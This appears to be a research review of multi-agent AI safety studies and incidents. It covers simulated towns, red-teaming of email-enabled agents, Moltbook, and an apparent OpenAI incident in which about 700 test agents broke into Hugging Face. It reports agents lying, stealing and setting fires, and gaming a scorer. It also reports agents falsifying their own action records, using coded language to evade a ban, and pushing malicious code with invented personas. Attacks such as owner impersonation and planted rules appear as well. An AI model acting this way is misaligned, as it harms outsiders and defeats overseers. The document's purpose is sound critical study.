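| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |

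The crime totals include successful punches, thefts and arsons, but not failed attempts or threats. The mixed town's total of 352 is uncertain because the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and Emergence doesn't explain the difference. The paper also gives two figures for arsons by one agent, Flora: 28 in a table and 56 in the narrative. These discrepancies are too small to affect the contrast between no crimes and hundreds, but they are a reason to ignore smaller differences.

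Emergence ran each town "several times" but doesn't say how many, and it reports one representative run of each. Akkil and colleagues write that the numbers varied between runs but each town's general character stayed the same.

#### What the agents had been told

All five towns had the same ten characters, each with a role, and some of the roles encouraged trouble. Emergence told the conflict mediator to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggested physical confrontations as one way to do it. It told the intelligence specialist to take what it could and to trade secrets or use them as weapons. Every agent also had to maintain its "influence", and the instructions listed punching as one way to do so, immediately followed by a statement that violence is criminal. The arson tool's description included the instruction to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or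 chaos".

An agent could reasonably read the instructions as an invitation to play a villain, so the number of crimes is a poor predictor of what the same model would do in an office. Still, the Claude agents had the same roles and tools as the Gemini agents and committed no crimes, so the instructions alone can't explain the 683 crimes in Gemini's town.

*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) presents Claude as the safest model, but Akkil and colleagues say the trial was not meant to rank models. Claude's town also had the most confirmed deceptions, with 18. Agents there told neighbours they had run out of credits and were about to shut down, when the town's ledger showed they still had credits. The count overstates the problem somewhat, because an agent that told the same lie to five neighbours was counted five times. Emergence says it prohibited deception, but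 the instructions, constitution and tool descriptions in the paper's appendix forbid only violence, theft and arson.

### Claude agents in the mixed town

The post's most important claim is that safety is a property of the whole population of agents rather than a fixed property of a model. Claude agents were peaceful in their own town, but Emergence reports that in the mixed town they "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft". Emergence suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

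This claim has very little evidence behind it. The mixed town had two Claude agents, and one of them, Lovely, committed no crimes. The other, Kade, threatened Flora once and then stole from it twice, all on day 10. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had burned down Kade's home twice. The paper does not count threats as crimes, so the evidence consists of two thefts among the Claude agents' 8,168 actions.

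The fires probably provoked Kade, which listed them in its threat. But retaliating against an arsonist is different from adopting its neighbours' habits. If Kade had learned that stealing was normal, we might expect it to have stolen from other agents too, or to have kept stealing, but it did neither.

We also don't know whether Kade would do the same again. Suppose that an agent's neighbours make no difference, and that a Claude agent was going to commit a crime in just one of the two towns. It would happen in the mixed town about half the time, so one run of each town is almost no evidence. If Emergence ran each town three times, and Claude agents committed crimes in all three mixed towns and none of the Claude towns, a split that clean would occur by chance in 1 case out of 20. With five runs of each, it would occur in 1 out of 252. (We have to count towns here because agents in the same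 town influence one another, so ten agents are not ten separate observations.)

Emergence ran each town more than once, so it may already have this evidence. Akkil and colleagues could report in how many runs of the mixed town a Claude agent committed a crime. That would show whether the difference is real, though not which feature of the mixed town caused it. One possible cause is that agents were more active there. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in the Claude town, so it had more than twice as many chances to break a rule.

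#### Other effects of mixing

The Grok agents changed much more. In their own town, 4.6% of their actions were violations, compared with only 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained them, which would be good news for anyone deploying agents from several companies together.

However, the roles differed too. In Grok's town, Grok agents played all ten characters, including the conflict mediator. In the mixed town they played only three, and a Gemini agent was the mediator. Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role, because the character Kade had a violation rate of 0.07% when it ran on Claude and 3.6% when it ran on Grok in Grok's town. But Kade also had different neighbours in the two cases. A fairer test would compare the three characters that ran on Grok in both towns. Emergence has released its logs, so other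 researchers may be able to do this.

Crime in the mixed town also levelled off after a steep rise. The paper suggests that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves, but the company's post mentions a simpler explanation, that seven of the ten agents had died.

### The sequel

Emergence started a second trial in June 2026, with newer models and eight towns. The trial lasted 16 days, and Emergence published the results in September. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes seven towns with one model each and one town with a mix of models, all with the same ten characters.

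This time, the researchers staged three shocks. On day 4, they began sending phishing messages that offered agents free credits for running some code. On day 10, a fake notice from the town hall claimed that human lawmakers planned to shut down leading AI projects, including the town. On day 13, they introduced a search tool that let agents read one another's private diaries, and openly said it came from a hack.

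The shocks bring the trial closer to an experiment, because the researchers know when each one happened and can compare behaviour before and after. But there was no town without shocks for comparison. Actualno's *Нова притеснителна симулация* reports that Grok's town died out on day 4. All the others went through the same three shocks. If agents became more secretive after day 10, the fake notice may have caused it, or the phishing six days earlier, or the passage of time. Running some towns without the notice would help to separate these explanations. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents voted to "kill" another agent based on claims they had not checked. It would be useful to know how often they did so in a town with no shocks.

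#### A private language?

Much of the press coverage was about language. According to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, the share of messages the researchers could not understand reached almost 55% in Gemini's town, 50% in GPT-5.5's and over 40% in Claude's. In the Qwen and Mistral towns, it nearly always stayed below 5%.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on reading agents' messages to supervise them. It isn't strong evidence that the agents were hiding anything, since people who work together also develop jargon. Some of the phrases the researchers could decipher were ordinary. "Clean null" meant that an agent had checked for a signal and found none, and "cold read" meant an independent check to settle a dispute.

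Gazzetta.gr's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο* reports a more worrying case, in which Claude agents stopped using the word "contact" after a ban on communicating with outsiders and continued in code. This would be deliberate evasion if the coded messages were about contacting outsiders. Researchers could check by hiding the ban from some towns and seeing whether the code appears there too.

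#### Emergence's recommendation

Emergence concludes that AI systems need "formally verified safety architectures", meaning safeguards with a mathematical proof that the software cannot do certain things. The company has a commercial interest in how people build such systems because, as Verdict notes, it develops autonomous agents for businesses and the software that coordinates them.

The recommendation may be sensible, but the first trial didn't test it, because none of the five towns had such an architecture. A verified safeguard could prevent a theft by blocking calls to the theft tool. The deceptions in Claude's town would be much harder to block, because agents lied in ordinary messages and their neighbours then chose to send them credits.

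### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used real software instead of a simulated town. They gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, file storage and unrestricted access to the command line of their own virtual machines. Two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each agent had an owner, but other researchers could also talk to it and were encouraged to find ways to make it misbehave.

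The paper describes eleven main cases, nearly all of them failures, and five more in which the agents withstood an attack.

#### Failures that a person caused

Most of the failures needed only one person and one agent. In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret from its owner and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email set-up. The email was still in the online mailbox.

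Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked for the full text of the email containing it. In a third case, a researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the impersonation in the existing chat because the user ID had not changed. But when the researcher opened a new private chat under the same false name, Ash accepted them as its owner, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and gave them administrative access.

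These are serious failures, but a single-agent test could find all three. They are relevant to multi-agent testing mainly as a warning that trials with several agents also turn up many failures unrelated to the other agents.

#### Failures that involved a second agent

In one such case, two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. Anyone who had looked only at the agents' messages would have wrongly concluded that their interaction alone kept the conversation going.

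The researchers then tried to produce a loop on purpose by telling Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages and ask a follow-up question each time. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, far fewer than the 27 million that Anthropic's swarm used to look for software flaws. The loop required two agents, but they were following instructions. More interestingly, Flux set up a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. However, Ash had done something similar alone when it was asked to monitor a file and started two programs that would never stop.

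In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server in a document the researcher could edit later. The researcher then added "holidays" with special rules, including one on which Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down. Ash sent Flux a manipulative email to try to get it to shut down.

A human wrote the harmful rule, so this was mostly an attack on one agent. But Ash also shared the constitution with other agents, without instructions to do so from the researcher or in the constitution itself. That step required a second agent, and a harmful rule could begin to spread this way, but the case doesn't show whether the recipients followed the rules or passed them on.

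#### Safe behaviour

The agents also resisted many attacks. One researcher tried to get an agent to post a disguised message telling other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and to spread false news. The agent decoded the message, recognised its purpose and refused to post it. It also rejected more than 14 attempts to unlock forbidden answers with fake system commands. In another attack, an agent refused to send an email with a forged sender address.

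Sometimes a second agent made things safer. One agent warned another that a researcher's request looked like manipulation, and the two agreed on a policy for handling such requests. An agent called Doug also taught another, Mira, how to download research papers, and they worked out together why his method failed on her machine. Tests of single agents would miss these benefits as well as the harms.

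The counts of eleven main cases and five resisted attacks don't show whether attacks usually work, because Shapira and colleagues did not record every failed attempt. Several of them had failed to impersonate the owner before somebody succeeded. They also report that humans prompted most of the agents' actions, and that the agents rarely took the initiative even when told to. The trial is therefore much better evidence of what people can make such agents do than of what the agents would do if left alone.

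### What these trials can establish

An open-ended trial can be valuable just by showing that something is possible under its conditions. Shapira and colleagues point out that one counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, while demonstrating that a system is robust takes a great deal of evidence. If a company claims that its agent will never give a stranger administrative access, Ash's behaviour is a good reason to doubt the claim for agents set up in the same way. How often the trick works hardly matters, because an attacker can keep trying.

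Frequency matters much more for behaviour that arises without an attacker, and the trials help very little in estimating it. Emergence logged 70,489 actions in its first trial. An alarming action that agents took once in every 10,000 would appear about seven times in those logs, and a researcher looking for such actions would probably find it. That is a sensible way to discover rare behaviour, but readers who see only the most striking episodes can't tell whether those episodes are typical.

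The trials are also weak evidence about causes, because Kade's neighbours, its role, the fires and ten days of accumulated memories were all present in the same run, and no other run changed just one of them.

The trials are still useful because they can suggest hypotheses for controlled experiments to test. Few people would have thought to test whether an agent would wipe its own email set-up to protect a stranger's secret. Long trials can also reveal behaviour that takes time to develop. Kade stole nothing for nine days, so an hour-long test would have missed the thefts. Researchers can also combine the two methods, as Anthropic did when it saw conflicts in real use and followed up with a repeated experiment.

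To confirm a discovery, researchers have to say in advance what they expect and then collect new data. They can't use the original logs to confirm it, because they chose the hypothesis to fit those logs.

### A prediction to test

Kade's thefts suggest the hypothesis that Claude agents steal to retaliate against those who harm them rather than because they see others stealing. To test it, researchers could put a Claude agent in Kade's role, surround it with scripted neighbours, and run three versions of the town 20 times each.

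In the first version, a neighbour burns down the agent's home twice. In the second, the neighbours burn and rob one another just as often but leave the agent alone. In the third, everyone obeys the rules. If the hypothesis is right, the agent should steal mostly in the first version, and mostly from the arsonist. If Emergence is right that agents pick up norms from their peers, the agent should also steal in the second version, from neighbours that never harmed it.

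Suppose the agent steals in 10 of the 20 runs in which a neighbour burns its home, and in 1 of the 20 in which it only sees others commit crimes. If theft were equally likely in both versions, a gap at least that large would appear in about 1 in 300 experiments. If the agent instead steals about equally often in both, and hardly ever when everyone obeys the rules, the retaliation hypothesis is wrong and Emergence's explanation looks much better. If it almost never steals in any version, Kade's thefts were probably a rare event that 20 runs are too few to explain.

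## Observation outside planned experiments: Moltbook and the Hugging Face incident

Emergence knew which agents were in its towns and what instructions they had. Groups of agents also form outside planned studies, and researchers then have to work from whatever records exist. Those records can cover thousands of agents on real systems, which few experiments can match. But it may be unclear who controlled the agents, and there is usually no similar group to compare them with.

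### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, opened in late January 2026. Within three days, more than 150,000 agents had registered. Some wrote about their own consciousness, some declared humanity obsolete, and some founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Others seemed to be inventing a private language. Screenshots spread quickly, and news reports presented the posts as behaviour the agents had developed on their own.

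That would have been emergent behaviour on a huge scale, but the agents had human owners who could tell them what to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) lists several early reasons for doubt. Security researchers at Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed to have. The news site 404 Media found that an unsecured database let people post as any agent they liked. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that several of the most popular screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the platform.

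These discoveries show that people could fake agents' posts and that some viral examples were misleading, but they don't show how much of the rest was human work. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studied the first three days of posts, called the question "fundamentally ambiguous". Li tried to answer it by looking at when agents posted.

#### Regular and irregular posting

Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that runs an agent at set intervals, typically of four hours or more. Each time, the agent looks at the site and decides whether to post. But its owner can also tell it to post at any time. Li reasoned that an agent should post at regular intervals if left alone and irregularly if its owner interferes.

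Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. An agent with four gaps of 4 hours each scores 0. An agent with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced.

The data covered 55,932 agents and 226,938 posts over 14 days. Only 9,838 agents (18%) had posted the five times needed for a score. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between. The agents classified as human-influenced were therefore just under a tenth of all agents.

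#### Where the viral themes came from

Li then traced six viral themes to their earliest posts and compared how common each theme was before and after the security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours in early February.

| Theme | Timing of the first poster | Fall in the theme's share after the restart | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human origin |
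| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human origin |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human origin |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Human origin |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

The explanation for "my human" is the most convincing, because Moltbook's instructions invited agents to share something they had "helped your human with today". Someone who read only the posts could have mistaken a prompted phrase for a custom the agents had developed themselves.

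For the other themes, Li's conclusion that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven" goes further than the evidence. Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but only four of the first posters had a classification, and few agents counted as autonomous. Four classified agents picked at random would have a 51% chance of including no autonomous agents and a 39% chance of including at least three human-influenced ones, so the first posters look much like the other agents on the site.

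Li also argues that themes became rarer after the restart because they had depended on human effort. But all six themes became rarer, even "my human", which Li attributes to the platform's instructions. Interest may have faded. The population was also changing, as more than 37,000 agents posted for the first time later in the fortnight, and promotional posts became more common.

#### Mistaking agents for people

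An agent that nobody interferes with can still post irregularly. Suppose it wakes every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time. The coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts would be about 0.7, so Li would not class it as autonomous. To score below 0.5, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes.

The shutdown could also distort the scores. An agent might post exactly every four hours for the whole fortnight, except while the site was down. If the 44-hour gap counts as one of its intervals, its coefficient is about 1.02, just high enough to class the agent as human-influenced.

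Regular posting also does not prove that an agent is autonomous. The agents that Li classed as autonomous typically posted 11.3 times a day, or about once every two hours, although Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between visits. Some of them may have been following a script. Li's data on comments show that human control can be automated. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in the first part of the data, nearly all of them on one day. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li concludes that people were running the accounts with scripts.

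Owners also wrote the files that set their agents' personalities. An agent that posts about consciousness every four hours may be following instructions its owner wrote a week earlier, and no analysis of the timing of its posts would reveal this.

Li checks the method mainly against the shutdown. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, and Li concludes that human-run agents returned first. But Li also reports that the share of autonomous agents rose from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to autonomous agents returning first, which contradicts the earlier conclusion. In any case, Moltbook had reset every login, so even an autonomous agent needed a person to reconnect it.

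Two other possible checks, the content of the posts and the characteristics of the owners' accounts, showed no significant relation to timing. Li acknowledges that the study had no posts whose true origin was known, and suggests experiments in which researchers know which agents people are prompting. These would show how often the method mistakes an agent for a person or a person for an agent.

#### Little sign of conversation

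Some of the data are evidence about emergence regardless of who controlled the accounts. If agents had developed a culture by talking to one another, we would expect conversations, but 93.8% of comments were replies to a post rather than to another comment. Li also cites Lin and colleagues, who had earlier found that over 93% of comments received no reply and that about a third of all messages were copies of popular templates.

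When one agent commented on another's post, the other commented on one of the first agent's posts in only about 1% of cases, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Li had only 11.6% of the comments, and a missing comment can make a two-way exchange look one-sided.

Agents could still have picked up ideas by reading posts and then writing their own, without replying to anyone. About 91% of the material on the six themes appeared in new posts rather than replies, but that would also happen if human owners were publishing what they liked. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need to know what each agent had read and what its owner had told it. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence either way on whether agents develop cultures.

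### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had much of the information that Li lacked, including the agents' original tasks and the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI did not pay them but could remove confidential information from their account. They say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

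#### How the agents found one another

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can attack software. Each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

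Many of ExploitGym's tasks were unintentionally impossible, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with these tasks looked for other ways to pass. Many searched a shared store from which OpenAI's agents installed software, and there they noticed traces of other agents' downloads.

On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It found that other agents could see the names of folders it created in the store, and it used a folder name to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

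Other agents had started another such board about five hours earlier, apparently without the founder of the main board knowing. Agents had also used one in June, and OpenAI erased it on 6 July when it replaced the software store. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised boards since at least May. This repeated behaviour suggests that the models readily look for one another when they can.

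#### A check that did not exist

Within hours, the agents found a way to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. Although OpenAI had not included this check, the agents spent days looking for ways around it, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

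An agent could have made this mistake alone by reading the same paper, but agents also passed it on through the board. When a new agent joined with the same task as the founder, the founder told it that the group could calculate the flag but that the scorer was strict about how agents obtained it. In this respect, the group did worse than its best-informed member could have done by ignoring the others and submitting the flag.

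#### Orders, customs and sacrifices

The new agent had a much larger budget than the founder. It received a file of notes from the founder and became an important coordinator. It issued hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often handed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

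The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could claim ownership of a shared file, ask the others to leave it alone, or veto a plan. These rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

It is usually hard to tell whether agents copy a custom or invent it separately, but here their written reasoning helps. When the board became crowded, one agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first folder. Later, another agent saw a similar inbox and wrote that it would follow the "new convention". From the posts alone, the custom would have seemed to spread from one inventor.

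Some experiments required a group of agents. OpenAI shuts an agent down once it submits its answer, so a lone agent can't watch the scorer to learn how it works. Before submitting, some agents on the board arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others afterward. This could not help the agents that did it, and it could cause them to fail. One such attempt revealed part of the command that OpenAI used to start the scorer.

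Other experiments were likely to ruin the run of whichever agent tried them. The coordinator often appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. One agent agreed to an experiment but then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent reminded it of its promise and argued that the reluctant agent had no chance of passing anyway, and that the result could save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent decided to go ahead, though the investigators did not confirm that it did.

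Wijk and colleagues judge that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of these things alone. Watching the scorer after submission clearly required more than one agent, because another had to remain to receive the information. It is less clear that work such as building modified versions of the programs under attack required a group, which may only have been faster. Nobody tested this by giving a lone agent the group's total budget. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period studied, and the investigators say it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

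#### The attack

The agents became interested in Hugging Face as a possible source of records from earlier runs that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face logins that someone had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers. By the afternoon, another agent could run its own programs there.

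Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join the attack, and about 700 took part in all. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and on 13 July Hugging Face blocked the rest.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part. Between three and six considered reporting other agents' actions to a human or someone else outside the group, but none tried to. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The successful attempts that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, but the researchers cannot rule out larger ones.

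### Did the group change its members?

In this incident, the group may have changed its members' behavior, so that agents that would otherwise have given up or cheated in some minor way attacked a company because other agents were doing it. Or agents that were already willing to cheat may have found one another and pooled what they knew. In the second case, the group would still be more dangerous than any member because it could do more, but testers might be able to find the willingness to cheat by giving a single agent an impossible task.

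#### Signs of influence

The sacrifices are good evidence that the group influenced its members. An agent trying only to pass its own task would have no reason to risk failing it so that others could learn about the scorer. In the case of the reluctant volunteer, we can even see an agent hesitate, receive a message and decide to continue.

Agents could also influence each other to behave better. One agent found it could send email from a system the group had broken into, and asked the board whether to write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent seems to have obeyed.

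The board's subject matter also changed. In the early hours, most of the activity was about valid solutions to the tasks, although the agents weren't supposed to be collaborating on them. By 10 July, most messages were about ways to trick the scorer. This shift is consistent with agents drawing one another into cheating, but it may also have happened because new agents kept joining, or because agents that had first looked for valid solutions turned to cheating once they realised that none existed.

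The sacrifices also have other possible explanations. Many of the volunteers thought they could no longer pass and so had little to lose. One OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If that training made them treat another agent's request as an instruction, a single agent might do the same when a tester sends it a similar request.

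#### Signs that the agents were already cheating

The way agents found the board supports the other explanation. They usually discovered it while searching the software store for a way to cheat, so they had started to cheat before any other agent could encourage them.

The agents' stated reasons for joining the attack also mostly concerned their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several labels for each. Of these, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 cited getting solutions or records of other runs. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 cited helping their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. As in MAEBE, the stated reasons may differ from the real ones.

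How quickly the agents joined is compatible with both explanations. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the attack before one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and the share then rose to over 90%. The enthusiasm of the agents already involved may have persuaded the rest. But agents that were already willing to break in and did not know how would have joined at the same moment. In that case, the group showed them how to break in without making them more willing to do it.

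#### Limits of the investigation

More transcripts selected the same way would not settle the matter. OpenAI chose the largest set, 1,196 transcripts, because they contained the message board's name. This was a sensible way to find out what happened on the board, but it left out agents that never found it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 20,000, the low end of that range, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them.

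Suppose that 1,000 agents with impossible tasks never found the board. If nearly all of them gave up, the board would look like an important cause of the attack. If many tried to break into outside companies on their own, the board would look more like a place where agents already prone to attack met each other. This comparison would still be imperfect, because the agents that found the board may have been the most persistent ones. Control arms, described in a later section, could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which agents can communicate.

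The 700 attackers also read the same board and used the same stolen logins, so they are not independent observations, just as the agents in one of Emergence's towns are not. If the agent that found the logins had not found them, perhaps none of the others would have attacked Hugging Face. As evidence of how often a group like this attacks a company, the incident is closer to a single observation.

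The facts are also somewhat uncertain. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of them, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. One of these AI analysts missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One failed to say clearly that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description.

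GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. They expect its summaries may make the agents seem better coordinated than they were, or their motives more innocent. Such distortion would affect simple message counts less than labels for motives or the choice of episodes to describe.

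#### What would help to settle it

Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigation also left out three questions that METR had earlier proposed for such cases: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

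With access to the model, researchers could rerun the same tasks with and without a message board. They could also stop a run just before an agent first read the board, restart it many times from that point with the board empty, and count how often the agent went on to attack an outside company. To find out whether training in collaboration was responsible, OpenAI would have to train a version of the model without it and give both versions the same tasks. If both joined the attack equally often, that training would be a poor explanation. Without such experiments, the transcripts are good evidence of what these agents did together but much weaker evidence of what each would have done alone.

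### Agents that left things for one another

A smaller incident later in July provides some evidence about agents that worked mostly alone. In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, describes giving agents a security challenge in a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, gave the agents internet access, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

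In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. This suggests that Sol can act against outsiders without 1,200 other agents around it, but one run in 35 is compatible with a true rate of such runs anywhere from about 0.5% to 15%. The result also provides little evidence about the internal model that most of the Hugging Face attackers used.

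Impossible tasks may have contributed here too. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond what AISI intended. But AISI notes that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

AISI intended to test one agent at a time, but the internet connected the runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. This made the test multi-agent by this report's definition.

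This makes AISI's numbers harder to interpret. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included unsanctioned actions, but AISI says most of the actions arose from one agent's sustained activity. If some of the later agents misbehaved only because they found its messages, 21% is too high an estimate of how often an agent starts such behaviour on its own.

AISI stopped its riskiest security tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced monitoring of tests as they run and tighter limits on internet access, and said that it could resume most of its evaluations (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The limits on internet access should also make results easier to interpret if they stop agents from leaving messages, accounts or files that agents in later runs could find.

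## How to tell whether interaction caused the result

A larger group of agents is more likely to include one that breaks a safety rule, even if the agents don't influence one another. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 4% of its runs. Researchers then put ten copies of it in one environment, and at least one copy breaks the rule in 34% of runs. Ten agents running separately would produce the same figure, because the chance that all ten obey the rule is 0.96^10, or about 66%.

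This is probably the most common error in comparisons between one agent and a group, and it gets worse as groups grow. Among 100 separate agents, at least one would break the rule in 98% of runs. An operator still has reason to worry, because one violation may be enough to do damage, but restricting the agents' messages wouldn't help.

The calculation assumes that the agents fail independently, and copies of one model often don't. Suppose that every copy commits a violation on the same 4% of tasks and none does on the others. Ten separate agents working on the same task would then include a violator in only 4% of runs, so a group rate of 34% would be strong evidence that interaction caused harm. Running ten separate agents on each task and counting the violations is therefore safer than relying on the calculation.

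### Five versions of one experiment

Running separate agents gives researchers one control arm. With five arms in all, they can separate the main explanations for a group's behaviour.

| Arm | Set-up | What it adds to the arm above |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | One agent does the whole task with the group's total token budget | |
| Separate agents | As many agents as in the group, with no contact | Several agents, each with part of the budget |
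| Unrelated messages | Each agent receives messages from a run on a different task | Text that seems to come from other agents |
| Replayed messages | Each agent receives messages from an earlier group run on the same task | Content that bears on the task |
| Full interaction | The agents exchange live messages | Agents that respond to one another |

The first arm guards against crediting a group with the benefits of more computation. In *AI Organizations*, Shen and colleagues controlled for this only in part, by allowing their single coding agent extra iterations. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that one agent matched or beat five kinds of multi-agent system on questions that take several steps to answer, when both had the same number of thinking tokens. The exception was when the single agent could no longer make good use of a long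 input. That result concerns accuracy, but more computation could also give an agent more time to notice a danger, or more chances to do something harmful.

Researchers should set the token budgets for the group and the single agent in advance. If they run the group first and then give the single agent as many tokens as the group used, the group's behaviour determines the single agent's budget. For example, a group that argues at length would use more tokens, so the single agent would get a larger budget. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) avoids matching on actual use for this reason.

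Equal budgets don't remove the other differences between one agent and a group, such as divided work. To find the effect of interaction, researchers should compare a fully interacting group with agents that work separately but have the same roles, instructions and share of the work. If they can run only two arms, they should run these.

#### Separate agents need time to think too

Interaction usually gives agents extra chances to reconsider, as it did in *MAEBE*. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) therefore compares an agent's revised answer after receiving a message with its revised answer without one. It counts the answers that messages corrected separately from those they made wrong, because messages that correct 20 answers and make 20 others wrong influence the agents but leave accuracy unchanged.

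Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) show how much difference the extra turns can make in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. Eight copies of a Qwen model talked in pairs for 30 rounds about how to divide a budget. Each copy took an unrelated ten-question personality test before and after. The researchers added up how far each agent's scores moved on five traits. In one of their two scenarios, the average movement was 0.76 for agents that had only read their instructions and 1.68 for agents that had also talked.

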